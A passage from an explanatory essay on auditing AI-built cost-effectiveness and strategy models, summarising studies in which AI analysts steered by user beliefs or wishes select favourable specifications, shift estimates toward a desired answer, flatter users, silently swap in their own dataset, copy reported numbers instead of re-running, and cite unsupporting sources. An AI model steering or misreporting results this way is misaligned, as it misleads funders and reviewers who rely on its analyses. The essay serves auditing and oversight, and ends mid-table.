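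The same thing could easily happen with the early-warning network. An AI that leaned towards the network would write "400 × 10", get 4,000 deaths averted and stop there. An AI that leaned towards the stockpile would get the same 4,000, note that networks seldom keep their full effect, assume it fades by 20% a year, and stop at 1,785. Each could defend its final model line by line. The two AIs stopped looking for problems at different points, but the finished models don't record that.

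An AI can reach a preferred answer by selecting which version of a model to report, even if it explored the versions without bias. Suppose one in five defensible versions favours the stockpile. If the versions were independent, an AI that built ten would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding at least one that does. Real versions share many assumptions, so the true chance is lower, but extra attempts are quick and cheap. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and $1.68 to fit its 100 specifications.

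### What the reviewers could see

Another AI agent first corrected the statistical inference in each headline analysis where necessary. A reviewer from a different developer, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, then judged whether the analysis contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. It passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas. The gaps described above come only from the reports that passed.

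Three human experts with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field judged each report in a sample of 40. They did not know the persona or that an AI had written the analysis. At least two of the three experts passed 31 of the 40 reports (78%).

These pass rates are less surprising because the reviewers saw only a structured summary of the one specification the agent had chosen, and nothing about the other 99. They were told to judge whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis, and that a different reasonable choice was not a mistake. They were therefore not asked to check how the agent had selected among reasonable choices. Most reviews of a finished strategy model have the same limit, because the reviewer gets one model and decides whether it is defensible.

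The verdicts were also rather noisy. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%). Two reviewers who passed reports at random, one 86% of the time and the other 78%, would agree about as often. Miao and colleagues therefore use a measure of agreement that is more reliable when pass rates are high, where 1 means perfect agreement. On this measure, agreement was 0.52 between the AI and the human majority and only 0.30 among the human experts. A different panel might have passed a somewhat different set of reports.

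### Whether a belief is enough

The two experiments had different results on how much it takes to steer an AI analyst. Bertran and colleagues found that beliefs moved the conclusions only modestly and that orders moved them a lot. Miao and colleagues found that a belief was sufficient. They acknowledge the conflict, and say that Bertran's study and *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) both show that explicit prompting can push AI analysts into inflating their estimates, while a directional framing alone shifts them only modestly.

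A third experiment, in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), used the same immigration survey as Miao and colleagues, but its results agreed with Bertran's. It ran each prompt 20 times on Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 20 times on Codex with GPT-5.5. Telling the agents that the researchers believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies hardly changed the average estimate. The number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. With only 20 runs per prompt for each agent, changes of that size could easily be chance, but a moderate real effect could also go undetected.

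| | Bertran and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Up to the AI | 100 specifications in ten rounds | Up to the AI |
| Reminders of the belief | None built in | Every round | None built in |
| Result compared | Verdict and p-value | One chosen estimate | Average of all estimates, and verdict |
| Effect of a belief alone | Modest | Large | None detected |

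Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, while Miao and colleagues let the agents choose among several outcomes and measures of immigration. This may explain some of the difference between their results, but not all of it, because Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps when they repeated their experiment with the outcome and the measure fixed.

The forced search is a better candidate explanation. Miao's agents had to fit 100 specifications and then choose one, so a belief could influence many decisions, and the final choice mattered most. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, so their comparison of estimates would not have shown whether an agent had picked out one flattering result. But the averaging doesn't explain why the verdicts barely changed.

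The wording of the prompts probably mattered as well. Miao and colleagues told their agents to recall their perspective at the start of every round. Their immigration personas also approached empirical work from that perspective and trusted their own judgement about which findings were most credible. That comes close to permission to select findings, so "belief-only" is not quite accurate for Miao's personas. Bertran's positive persona, in contrast, had to stay transparent about how strong the evidence was. None of the three teams varied the reminders and the forced choice separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

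For someone commissioning a model, the difference between the designs may matter more than the conclusion about belief. A funder who mentions once that her board is keen on the network is roughly in the position of Bertran's positive persona. If she spends an afternoon asking for revisions and her preference comes up each time, her situation is closer to the conditions in which Miao and colleagues found large gaps.

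### Wishes and altered verdicts

Many requests fall somewhere between stating a belief and giving an order. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested one such request on simulated data, so they knew the right answer. The data covered prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger that had raised average prices by 4.17% by the end of the period. A competent analysis that averages over the whole period finds a rise of about 2%. They gave the data to fourteen language models with one of three openings, which said that the user wanted to determine whether mergers raise prices, to show that they do, or to show that they don't.

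The models that were most accurate under the neutral wording were often the ones that shifted most when the user wanted to show no price rise. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, for example, fell strongly towards zero. Fourteen models are too few to establish a general rule, and the request was partly an instruction, because it also told the AI to use the data to show the desired result. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a more capable system is harder to steer. These shifts also moved the estimates away from a known correct answer, whereas in the immigration studies nobody knows which camp is right.

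Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. With Claude Code, the number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20. The estimates behind those verdicts barely changed. The average share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the margin of error. The instruction had little effect on Codex, where the number of runs declaring support rose from 3 to 5.

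Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule specifies in advance what result would count as support, for example that four of the six outcomes must show a significant fall. Nine of Claude Code's 20 plans had no such rule under the neutral prompt, compared with 12 under the instruction to find support. Claude Code declared support in at least 10 of those 12 runs.

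This explanation seems incomplete. If 18 runs declared support and only 12 lacked a rule, then at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also declared support. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt. So having a rule offered little protection when the conclusion didn't apply it. In a strategy model, the equivalent rule might be "recommend whichever option costs less per death averted", and an auditor should check that the recommendation in the summary follows from it.

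### Leanings that nobody asks for

Comparing an AI's results under opposite personas can't reveal a bias that stays the same under every instruction, because that bias cancels out. Detecting it requires an outside benchmark, such as human analysts' results or a known correct answer.

Alizadeh and colleagues provide a human benchmark for the neutral prompt. In a sample of 20 human teams, 22% of the estimates were significantly negative and 19% significantly positive. For Claude Code, 19% were significantly negative and 4% significantly positive, although nobody had asked it to avoid positive results. Its main specifications included both the stock and the flow of migrants, which none of the 342 human specifications did. Half of its runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier published study, compared with a quarter of the human teams. These habits may be better or worse than the human ones,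 but they are still leanings, and they will recur when a user runs Claude Code repeatedly.

The two AI agents also resembled each other more than either resembled the human analysts. The median share of analytical decisions that two specifications had in common was 0.55 between Claude Code and Codex, 0.38 between Claude Code and the humans, and 0.45 between Codex and the humans. An auditor who checks one company's AI with another's therefore gets a less independent opinion than it might seem. Bertran and colleagues also found that different language models could reach quite different support rates under the same persona, so the choice of system matters too.

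The best-documented leaning in AI models is a tendency to agree with the user, though most of the evidence comes from personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. Anthropic used an automatic classifier and found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted on Willison's blog, 2026). The two sets of figures measure different things and can't be compared directly. Relationships and spirituality are subjects where little outside evidence can contradict a pleasing answer, which may be relevant.

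None of these studies tested whether an AI favours options that involve AI, or its developer's products and interests. For a funder comparing an AI-based warning system with a stockpile of medicine, for example, such a bias would matter more than a general tendency to please users.

### From data analysis to strategy models

The personas show what an AI analyst can do when the prompt supplies a motive, but not how often one acts on a motive of its own. Bertran and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis disclose the exact prompts along with the code and data. This would expose a persona, but wouldn't reveal a leaning that came from training.

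These experiments found that a series of acceptable choices can lead to a chosen conclusion, and that reviewers who see only the last version tend to accept it. This finding carries over to strategy models, where there is good reason to expect the problem to be worse. Every specification in the experiments had to be fitted to the same dataset, which limited how far an analyst could move the answer. A strategy model usually has no such dataset. No survey settles how fast a network that doesn't exist yet will lose its effect, how many steps the warning chain has or whether running costs count. The modeller also chooses the time span and the output measure, which Bertran's analysts could not do.

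One advantage of a strategy model over a regression is that it can be very short. A funder with no statistical training can question the constant effect in "400 × 10", but she would struggle to question the choice between two measures of migration. Brevity helps only with the assumptions that appear in the equation, and the advantage shrinks as AI systems write longer models.

Another result from Bertran and colleagues suggests a way to limit steering. They gave AI analysts the written specification that one human team had used in the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, and the choices the specification left open didn't change the conclusion. This test covered only one specification and one well-known dataset, and a written method can still be wrong. But if a funder sets the time span and the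 list of costs before the AI starts work, the AI has fewer decisions to make after it has seen the results.

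## Fixing the question and getting the full record

An audit begins before the model exists, with a page on which the person making the decision writes down the question. For the $10 million, the page might read:

- **Decision:** which project gets the whole $10 million.
- **Options:** the early-warning network or the stockpile.
- **Output measure:** dollars of the grant per death averted.
- **Time span:** ten years.
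- **Rule:** fund whichever option costs less per death averted.
- **What would change the choice:** the funder leans towards the network, and will switch if it averts fewer deaths over the ten years than the stockpile.

Each line settles a choice that could otherwise reverse the ranking later. For example, measuring only grant dollars leaves out the network's running costs. The funder may prefer to count them, but she should decide now, before she learns that counting them would put the stockpile ahead. This is also the easiest time to add an option.

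The last line on the page comes from work on causal analysis. In *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, Ashton (2026) proposes that anyone using AI to support a causal claim should first state what the method requires of the data, check that the data meet those requirements, and say what result would count against the claim. She argues that AI makes this more urgent because a conversation with an AI leaves no auditable record unless someone deliberately keeps one. A new version of the analysis takes seconds, and each requested change feels like a refinement but is another draw from the possible results.

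Ashton argues for the proposal using composite examples but doesn't test it. She also acknowledges that an analyst who has promised to check an assumption can simply ask the AI whether it holds and get the "yes" they were hoping for.

### Preregistration

Researchers call such a plan a preregistration if they publish it before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results than other studies. We would expect this if preregistration limits selective reporting, although researchers who preregister may also be more careful in general.

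Vaccaro shows how freely researchers can select a result when nobody sets a plan in advance. She simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in the language model, the wording, the treatment of outliers and other details. Depending on the version, a researcher could report that language models show strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect.

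A plan only helps if someone checks that the analysis follows it. In the immigration experiments, Claude Code sometimes wrote a decision rule into its plan but didn't apply it in its conclusion. The funder should keep her own copy of the plan and apply the rule herself.

### Choosing the structure blind

Particle physicists often use blind analysis, hiding the answer from themselves until they have settled their method. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a version for AI agents. The agents develop the analysis on simulated data, then try it on 10% of the real data. The pipeline then halts, and a person reads a summary of the draft and decides whether to release the rest of the data, ask for changes or stop the project.

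The funder can withhold the numbers when a strategy model has no dataset to withhold, which is often the case. She first asks the AI for the equations, with letters in place of values. The AI can still tell that a fading effect would hurt the network, but not whether it would fade enough to change the recommendation.

She can also mask the options by calling them Programme 1 and Programme 2 and not saying which one the board prefers. This makes it harder for an AI to favour technology or the board's preferred option.

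However, an AI can sometimes infer the masked details from the rest of the description. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026), researchers removed the treatment from descriptions of clinical trials and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to guess it. The model named the exact drug in 20.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% by chance. The funder can test her own mask by giving the masked description to a fresh AI session and asking it to identify the two programmes.

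If the AI guesses correctly, she can remove more detail, but only up to a point, because an AI that doesn't know that Programme 1 depends on ageing equipment and trained staff has little reason to include a fade. Masking also won't correct a habit that the AI applies to every option, such as treating all yearly benefits as permanent. Swapping the option names after the model is built is a separate test and belongs with the tests of structure.

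### What to ask for on delivery

When the AI delivers the model, the auditor should ask for four things:

- **Runnable code**, with every input file.
- **The exact prompts**, including any standing instructions, with the AI model's version and settings.
- **The log** of every version the AI tried, including the ones it dropped, with their results.
- **A list of assumptions**, including what the model leaves out.

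The code matters because a model rebuilt from a written description can give a different result from the original. NICE, the agency that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, worked with a company whose AI tool rebuilt a US model of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab from its published report. NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) reports that the rebuilt model produced a result of $360,000 per quality-adjusted life year gained, compared with $236,000 in the original. The results probably differed because the two models used different starting costs for each age group.

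Vaccaro recommends recording prompts word for word, because small changes in wording can change what an AI does. She also wants researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried. Someone who tried fifteen wordings may have done nothing wrong, but may have kept the final one because it gave the expected answer.

The auditor should also note which choices were made before the results came in. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes an AI platform for brain-imaging research and makes this distinction among its case studies. In some, the platform held the AI to commitments made before the run, but it could only review the finished work of a schizophrenia study that ran elsewhere. A ten-year time span is better evidence of good faith if it appears on the funder's page than if the AI defends it afterwards.

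### Evidence that logs and code help

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much an auditor gains from seeing the full record. They used two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research from first idea to finished paper. They looked for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and selecting the best result after seeing the test scores.

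For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained the fault. An AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged the projects under two conditions: with the paper alone, and with the paper, logs and code.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Faulty projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

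The F1 score combines the share of faults the auditor caught with the share of its flags that were correct, and a perfect auditor would score 1. With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as a coin toss. For selecting the best result, the fault most like steering, the share of faulty projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%.

The logs also showed choices that the papers left out. In one run, a system made up its own dataset instead of using the one it was given. According to the log, it did this to speed up training or prototyping, but the paper didn't mention the switch.

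Another experiment shows why the dropped versions matter. Luo and colleagues gave one system's selection step five candidate projects, ranked by their training and validation scores. The system never chose the lowest-ranked candidate when the test scores followed the same ranking, but it chose that candidate 49% of the time when the researchers reversed the test scores. The chosen project's paper would show no sign of a problem, and only the log would show the four alternatives.

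The gain from logs and code may be smaller in practice, because Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults by hand and edited the logs to match, so evidence of those faults was certain to be there. Also, if only one project in ten were faulty, more than three quarters of the AI auditor's flags would be false alarms. A person therefore still has to open the code at the flagged point and decide whether anything is wrong.

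### Comparing the code with the write-up

Some of the comparison is mechanical. The checklist in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) includes confirming that every function named in the report exists in the code, that every parameter value matches, and that the reported results agree with the raw output files.

Omissions are harder to catch. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an automated check in which a language model compares a paper's method section with the code. A paper fails only if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm, and missing details are acceptable. That standard is reasonable for a research paper, but in a strategy model a missing detail may change the answer.

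*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that can find such omissions. The tool first divides the code so that every line belongs either to a decision or to a category of non-decision, such as loading a file or drawing a chart. If the division misses any lines, the tool rejects it and tries again. It then splits the write-up into claims and links each decision in the code to the claims that describe it.

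A decision in the code with no matching claim in the write-up is a silent decision. If a claim describes a decision differently from the code, the tool records a misalignment. Because the tool accounts for every line, the auditor doesn't have to guess in advance what the write-up might have left out.

Balaji and colleagues tried the tool on 204 of the AI analyses of football referees from Bertran's study and 19 by human teams. It extracted 3,946 decisions and grouped them into 777 distinct options at 317 forks, which are questions with mutually exclusive answers. Seventeen forks were pivotal, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and the analysts were split over the answer.

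Between 7% and 9% of the decisions were silent. Readers without the code would miss far more, because the prose alone showed only about 64% of the decisions in the AI reports and 53% in the human ones. A standard checklist would not have closed the gap, because 60% of the most common decision points had no counterpart in the list that Bertran's team had drawn up for the same analyses.

The silent-decision rate is only a rough figure. It about doubled when Balaji and colleagues switched the language model that did the reading from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet, and they don't know which result is more accurate. The extraction costs only about $2 per analysis, so an auditor could run it with two language models and look at everything that either one flags.

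The model of the early-warning network multiplies the yearly deaths averted by the duration, on the assumption that the effect is the same every year. The write-up gives both numbers but omits that assumption.

An automatic tool could easily miss this, because it might link the multiplication to the sentence about the duration and treat the line as described. For a short model, the auditor can check more reliably by going through the code by hand and writing down what must be true for each line to be right. For "400 × 10", the effect must stay the same for ten years. She then looks for that statement in the write-up and the list of assumptions. Since it appears in neither, she adds it to the list as an assumption without a source. She doesn't change the model yet, because she doesn't know whether the effect fades or how fast.

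### Verification

Verification means checking that the code does what its description says. Reviewers in health economics often use checklists for this, but *Technical validation of health economic models* reviewed 30 validation checklists and found that only eight covered technical aspects. *A verification tool* describes one that does, TECH-VER, which covers the input calculations, the movement of patients between health states, the results, the uncertainty analysis and some overall checks.

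Coyle, Haines and Lee recommend starting with black-box tests, in which the reviewer changes an input and checks whether the output responds as it should. White-box tests, in which the reviewer reads the code, come afterwards.

NICE's *Validation checklist* (2025) lists 14 tests, each with an expected outcome. If the reviewer sets all costs to zero, the total cost should be £0. If the reviewer makes every treatment equally effective, health outcomes should be equal apart from differences in side effects. If the reviewer shortens the time span, total costs and QALYs should fall.

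AI can run these tests. In *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?*, Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini apply 13 tests from the checklist to a NICE model of asthma treatment. The model passed 12 and failed the other because the user had not fully updated a table of quality-of-life values. It passed that test once the table was corrected. The model had already been through NICE's own checks, so the result mainly shows that the AI can run the tests and recognise a sound model. It gives little evidence of how many errors the AI would catch in a bad one.

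*AUTOMATED TECHNICAL VERIFICATION OF HEALTH ECONOMIC MODELS USING A GENERATIVE-AI AGENT* provides better evidence on that question, though Pandey, Kaur and Singh were testing an agent developed at their own consultancy. The agent detected 88% of the 120 errors they planted in 25 models. It took an average of 9 minutes per model, while expert reviewers took 6.2 hours. It most often missed errors that require structural judgement to spot, such as a survival curve extended unsuitably.

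Another AI-built model, which estimates the cost-effectiveness of semaglutide for a liver disease over 40 years, had two faults that these tests missed. In *AI-DRIVEN ISPOR-SMDM VALIDATION OF AN EXCEL-BASED COST-EFFECTIVENESS MODEL*, Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues report that it passed all 25 of its built-in checks and all 11 extreme-value tests. Yet no formula used its parameter for the 12% of patients who stop taking the drug each year. The model also counted the drug's cost for every living patient, including those in disease stages where they wouldn't receive it. A separate AI review of the model's structure found both faults.

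An auditor can find an unused parameter fairly easily by listing every input and searching for the formulas that use it, but this doesn't work for the fade in the network model, which has no parameter.

The network model would also pass the black-box tests. If the auditor sets the yearly effect to zero, the network averts no deaths, and if she halves the duration, the total falls from 4,000 to 2,000. A version in which the effect fades by 20% a year passes too, and halving the duration cuts its total from 1,785 to 1,345. So verification can't help her choose between the two versions, even though they lead to different recommendations.

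If the AI added a sentence saying that it assumes a constant effect, the decision would no longer be silent. The write-up would match the code and every test would still pass, but the model would favour the network just as strongly. *A Cardiovascular Care Pathway Supported by Remote Patient Management* describes a human-built Dutch model. The researchers checked it with TECH-VER and stated their assumption that the programme's effect doesn't fade. They also tested that assumption in separate scenarios, which TECH-VER's checks of the code could not do.

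A checklist can include questions about structure. One item in the tool by Coyle and colleagues requires the modeller either to let users explore a fading treatment effect or to give evidence that the effect lasts. The network model would fail that item. But someone had to think of fading effects in advance, and no checklist can cover every assumption that might matter.

### Checking the log by re-running

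Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss faults that never appear in the log, and even careful projects can lose records. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), the researchers deposited their plan and code with an outside archive before they trained any models. They disclosed that their software then evaluated results as they came in, which broke the plan's embargo, and that they no longer have some of the transcripts and audit outputs.

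An auditor shouldn't rely on an AI's own summary of what it tried. The software that runs the AI can usually record every call automatically, and she can compare that record with the summary. If the record contains 40 runs of the strategy model but the summary describes six versions, she should ask what happened in the other runs.

She can also re-run the work, starting with the delivered code on a clean computer to see whether it still gives $2,500 and $4,000 per death averted. If it doesn't, the record is missing a file, a setting or a manual change. She then runs some of the dropped versions and compares their results with the log.

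If the auditor gives this job to another AI, she should withhold the reported results. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) cites a test in which AI agents that had the original paper sometimes copied its numbers when missing materials made a real re-run impossible. A mismatch may also be the auditor's own mistake. The same paper describes how the organisers of a reproduction project had compared running times in different units, so they withdrew their claim that another paper was wrong.

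Building some of these checks into the code makes them easier to re-run. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* used AI to write much of its analysis code. Each script checks its results against known control numbers, and a separate script recalculates the main figures from the patient data.

Finally, the auditor can give the original prompts to the same version of the AI several times and compare the models it builds. Suppose the delivered model has no fade, but 16 of 20 new models include one. The delivered model could still be an honest first attempt, since one run in five also left out the fade, but she has good reason to ask whether an earlier version included a fade and was dropped. If all 20 leave it out, selection is a less likely explanation, and the AI probably tends to treat effects as constant.

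## Tracing each number to its source

Once the auditor has the code and the list of assumptions, she can check each parameter's provenance, meaning where the number came from. She asks five questions about each one:

1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Does it contain the number?
3. Does it measure the same quantity, in the same kind of population and over the same period?
4. Did the modeller carry over the source's uncertainty?
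5. What other sources were available, and why did the modeller pick this one?

Suppose the AI took the network's 400 deaths averted a year from a study of a similar network in another region. The study exists, and it compares deaths before and after that network opened. Searching it for "400" finds nothing, because it reports 800 deaths averted over the first two years, which is 400 a year. It measures the same quantity as the model, in a very similar population. But it covers a shorter period than the model, so it supports the figure only for a network's first two years. The auditor notes this beside the assumption that the effect stays constant, which she has already listed as having no source.

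### Citations that fail

AI systems get citations wrong often enough that the auditor has to open every source herself. An AI can invent a reference, or it can cite a real paper with the wrong authors, title or year, as *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) explains. A reference with such errors may still lead to sound evidence, so she should search for the title and the authors separately before she rejects the number.

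The failure rate for references depends heavily on the model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), which covers ten language models, reports that 11.4% of academic references from GPT-5-mini could not be verified, compared with 56.8% from Claude Haiku 4.5. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a similar test of 13 models, in which between 14% and 95% of references were invalid. Letting the models search online did not consistently help.

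Web addresses were more reliable in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), which tested ten AI systems. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not open. Between 3% and 13% were also missing from the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, so they probably never existed, although the archive may have missed some real pages. In a second test with three other models, health was one of the worse fields, and 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links there were dead. But when Rao and colleagues gave the three models a link checker and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all of them.

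A working link is weak evidence for the claim attached to it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then used an AI judge to compare each cited claim with the linked page. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When the researchers let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4.

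These figures may overstate the problem. The judge marked uncertain cases as unsupported. The software also attached each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, including some the citation may not have been meant to cover. Newer AI models may do better, and none of these tests covered strategy models. Still, an auditor who only clicks the links would miss the most common fault.

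### A range that is too narrow

The study of the other network gives a standard error of 200 deaths a year, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 792. The AI's range is 300 to 500. If the study's errors follow a bell curve, the AI's range has about a 38% chance of containing the true value.

The range probably didn't come from the study. It is exactly 400 plus or minus 25%, and the stockpile's range of 1,875 to 3,125 is exactly 2,500 plus or minus 25%, which suggests that the AI applied a rule of thumb to both. The auditor should trace the stockpile's uncertainty just as carefully, because widening the range for only one option would introduce a new bias.

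With the corrected range, the base case still favours the network, but that recommendation looks less safe. Over ten years the network ties with the stockpile at 250 deaths averted a year, and every value in the AI's range is above that. If we take the study at face value, there is about a 23% chance that the true figure is below 250.

Every later test that varies the inputs depends on these ranges. Saltelli's 2011 talk *Sensitivity auditing* gives an example from a human-built model of the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The modellers assumed that water seeps through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year, but later evidence suggested that the rate might be about 3,000 millimetres a year. If so, Saltelli argues, a sensitivity analysis over the original range was useless, however carefully the modellers did it.

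### The tariff formula

A source can exist and contain a relevant result, yet measure something other than what the model needs. A well-known example is the formula behind the "reciprocal" tariffs that President Trump announced on 2 April 2025. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) published it in USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*. The formula gives the tariff that would supposedly bring trade with each country into balance:

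tariff = trade deficit / (ε × φ × imports)

Here ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which imports fall when import prices rise by 1%, and φ (phi) is the pass-through, the share of a tariff that shows up in import prices. USTR set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. These multiply to 1, so the formula reduces to the trade deficit divided by imports. The administration then halved the result and applied a minimum of 10%.

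To justify the 0.25, USTR cited a study in which Alberto Cavallo and three other economists examined earlier US tariffs on Chinese goods. USTR wrote that pass-through to retail prices had been low, but it defines φ as pass-through to import prices. Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out the mismatch on AEI's site two days after the announcement.

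Brent Neiman, who co-wrote the study, agreed in The Salt Lake Tribune's *The Trump White House cited my research to justify tariffs* (2025). He and his colleagues had found that a 20% tariff made importers pay nearly 19% more, a pass-through of about 95%. The low figure came from a separate result about listed prices at two retailers. Neiman did not know where 25% came from, or whether it was related to his work. Fortune (2025) reported that Cavallo also wrote on X that pass-through to import prices was close to 1, which would make the tariffs about four times smaller.

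AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) quotes an unnamed White House official who called the objection absurd because people choose between cars based on retail prices. The official added that USTR had been cautious about ε. USTR acknowledged recent evidence that ε is near 2 in the long run, but used 4. A value of 2 would have doubled the tariffs.

The table applies the formula, before the halving, to an invented country whose trade deficit is half the value of its imports:

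| ε | φ | Tariff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 (USTR's choice) | 50% |
| 4 | 0.945 (the study's import-price result) | 13% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.945 | 26% |

The official was right about ε, but that doesn't justify USTR's φ. A formula based on retail prices could be consistent if ε were also measured against retail prices. USTR's ε is measured against import prices. With an ε of 2 and the study's pass-through, the tariff is about half of USTR's figure.

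Later evidence also supports a high pass-through. Fakti's *A year after they were imposed, Trumps tariffs are a failure* cites a February 2026 New York Federal Reserve report that found US businesses and consumers bore nearly 90% of the tariffs' cost. The Supreme Court ruled the same month that the president had exceeded his authority in imposing the tariffs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A year after 'Liberation Day,' what did Trump's tariffs achieve?* (2026).

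Some commentators alleged that an AI had devised the formula. Their evidence, described in another Fortune (2025) article, was that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all suggested something similar when users asked for an easy way to solve trade deficits. This is weak evidence, because a person could also easily think of dividing a deficit by imports. Officials gave conflicting accounts of who was responsible, and nobody has established that an AI was involved. *Regime Change*, a 2026 book by two New York Times reporters, attributes the calculation to Trump and his adviser Peter Navarro, according to Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'*.

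### Choosing among true sources

USTR at least told readers that estimates of ε ranged from about 2 to 4. Most models cite one source for each number, so readers don't learn what other estimates were available. That makes the choice of source the most important thing to check for steering. For each number, an AI could choose whichever estimate helps the network, and every citation would still be real, accurate and relevant.

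To check for this, the auditor needs a search that doesn't start from the model's answer:

1. Write down what makes a value eligible, such as the type of network, the kind of population and the minimum quality of study.
2. Give only those rules to a person or a fresh AI session, without the model, its recommendation or the chosen value.
3. Collect every eligible value, along with its uncertainty.
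4. Place the chosen value among them, and note which option it favours compared with the median.
5. Ask for the reason behind any choice that is far from the median, and look in the log for sources that the AI opened but didn't cite.

The log may also contain the AI's search terms. A search for "evidence that early-warning networks save lives" will find different studies from a search for "early-warning network evaluation". Herald Business relays a human example from *Regime Change*, in which Trump dismissed the US Trade Representative's figures on other countries' tariffs and told an aide to search Google for the real ones.

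One extreme choice is weak evidence of steering. If the search turned up eight other studies of comparable networks, all with estimates below 400, the AI would have picked the highest of nine. A random pick would do that one time in nine, and the highest estimate may come from the best study. A pattern across many parameters is stronger evidence. Suppose a longer model has ten parameters with several eligible values each, and nine of the ten choices favour the network. If the choices were independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the median, at least nine would favour the network only about 1% of the time. Real choices are less independent, since one study may supply several of the numbers.

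The auditor also has to consider how much each choice matters. USTR's ε of 4 halved the tariffs compared with a value of 2, while its φ made them almost four times as large as the study's import-price result would have. Simply counting the choices would show one in each direction and no lean, even though together they nearly doubled the tariffs. It is therefore worth rerunning the model with every parameter set to its median value at once. If the recommendation changes, it depended on the choice of sources, and the AI or its user should have to defend the choices that mattered.

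The eligibility rules for this check can be biased, so the auditor should write them before she sees any values. If researchers tend to publish only studies of networks that worked, the median will be too high, and a chosen value in the middle of the set will look fairer than it is. If the search finds no eligible study other than the one that gave the 400, the AI had nothing to select from, but the whole estimate depends on a single uncertain result.

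### Grading a number with NUSAP

Two numbers can both have real sources but differ greatly in reliability. PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, describes a method for recording this difference, called NUSAP, in its guidance on uncertainty. The name stands for the five things to write down about a number: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Assessment is an overall judgement, such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic". Pedigree is a set of scores for how people produced the number.

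| | As the AI delivered it | After tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 400 | 400 |
| Unit | Deaths averted a year | Deaths averted a year, in the first two years |
| Spread | 300 to 500 | Standard error of 200 |
| Assessment | None | Possibly optimistic |
| Pedigree | None | 3, 2, 2, 0 |

"Possibly optimistic" is there because a before-and-after comparison credits the network with any fall in deaths, including one caused by a mild season.

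The pedigree scores run from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) on each of four criteria. The wording below follows a matrix for emissions data in PBL's guidance. Other kinds of information may need different criteria, but these suit the network well enough.

| Criterion | What earns a 4 | Score for the 400 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
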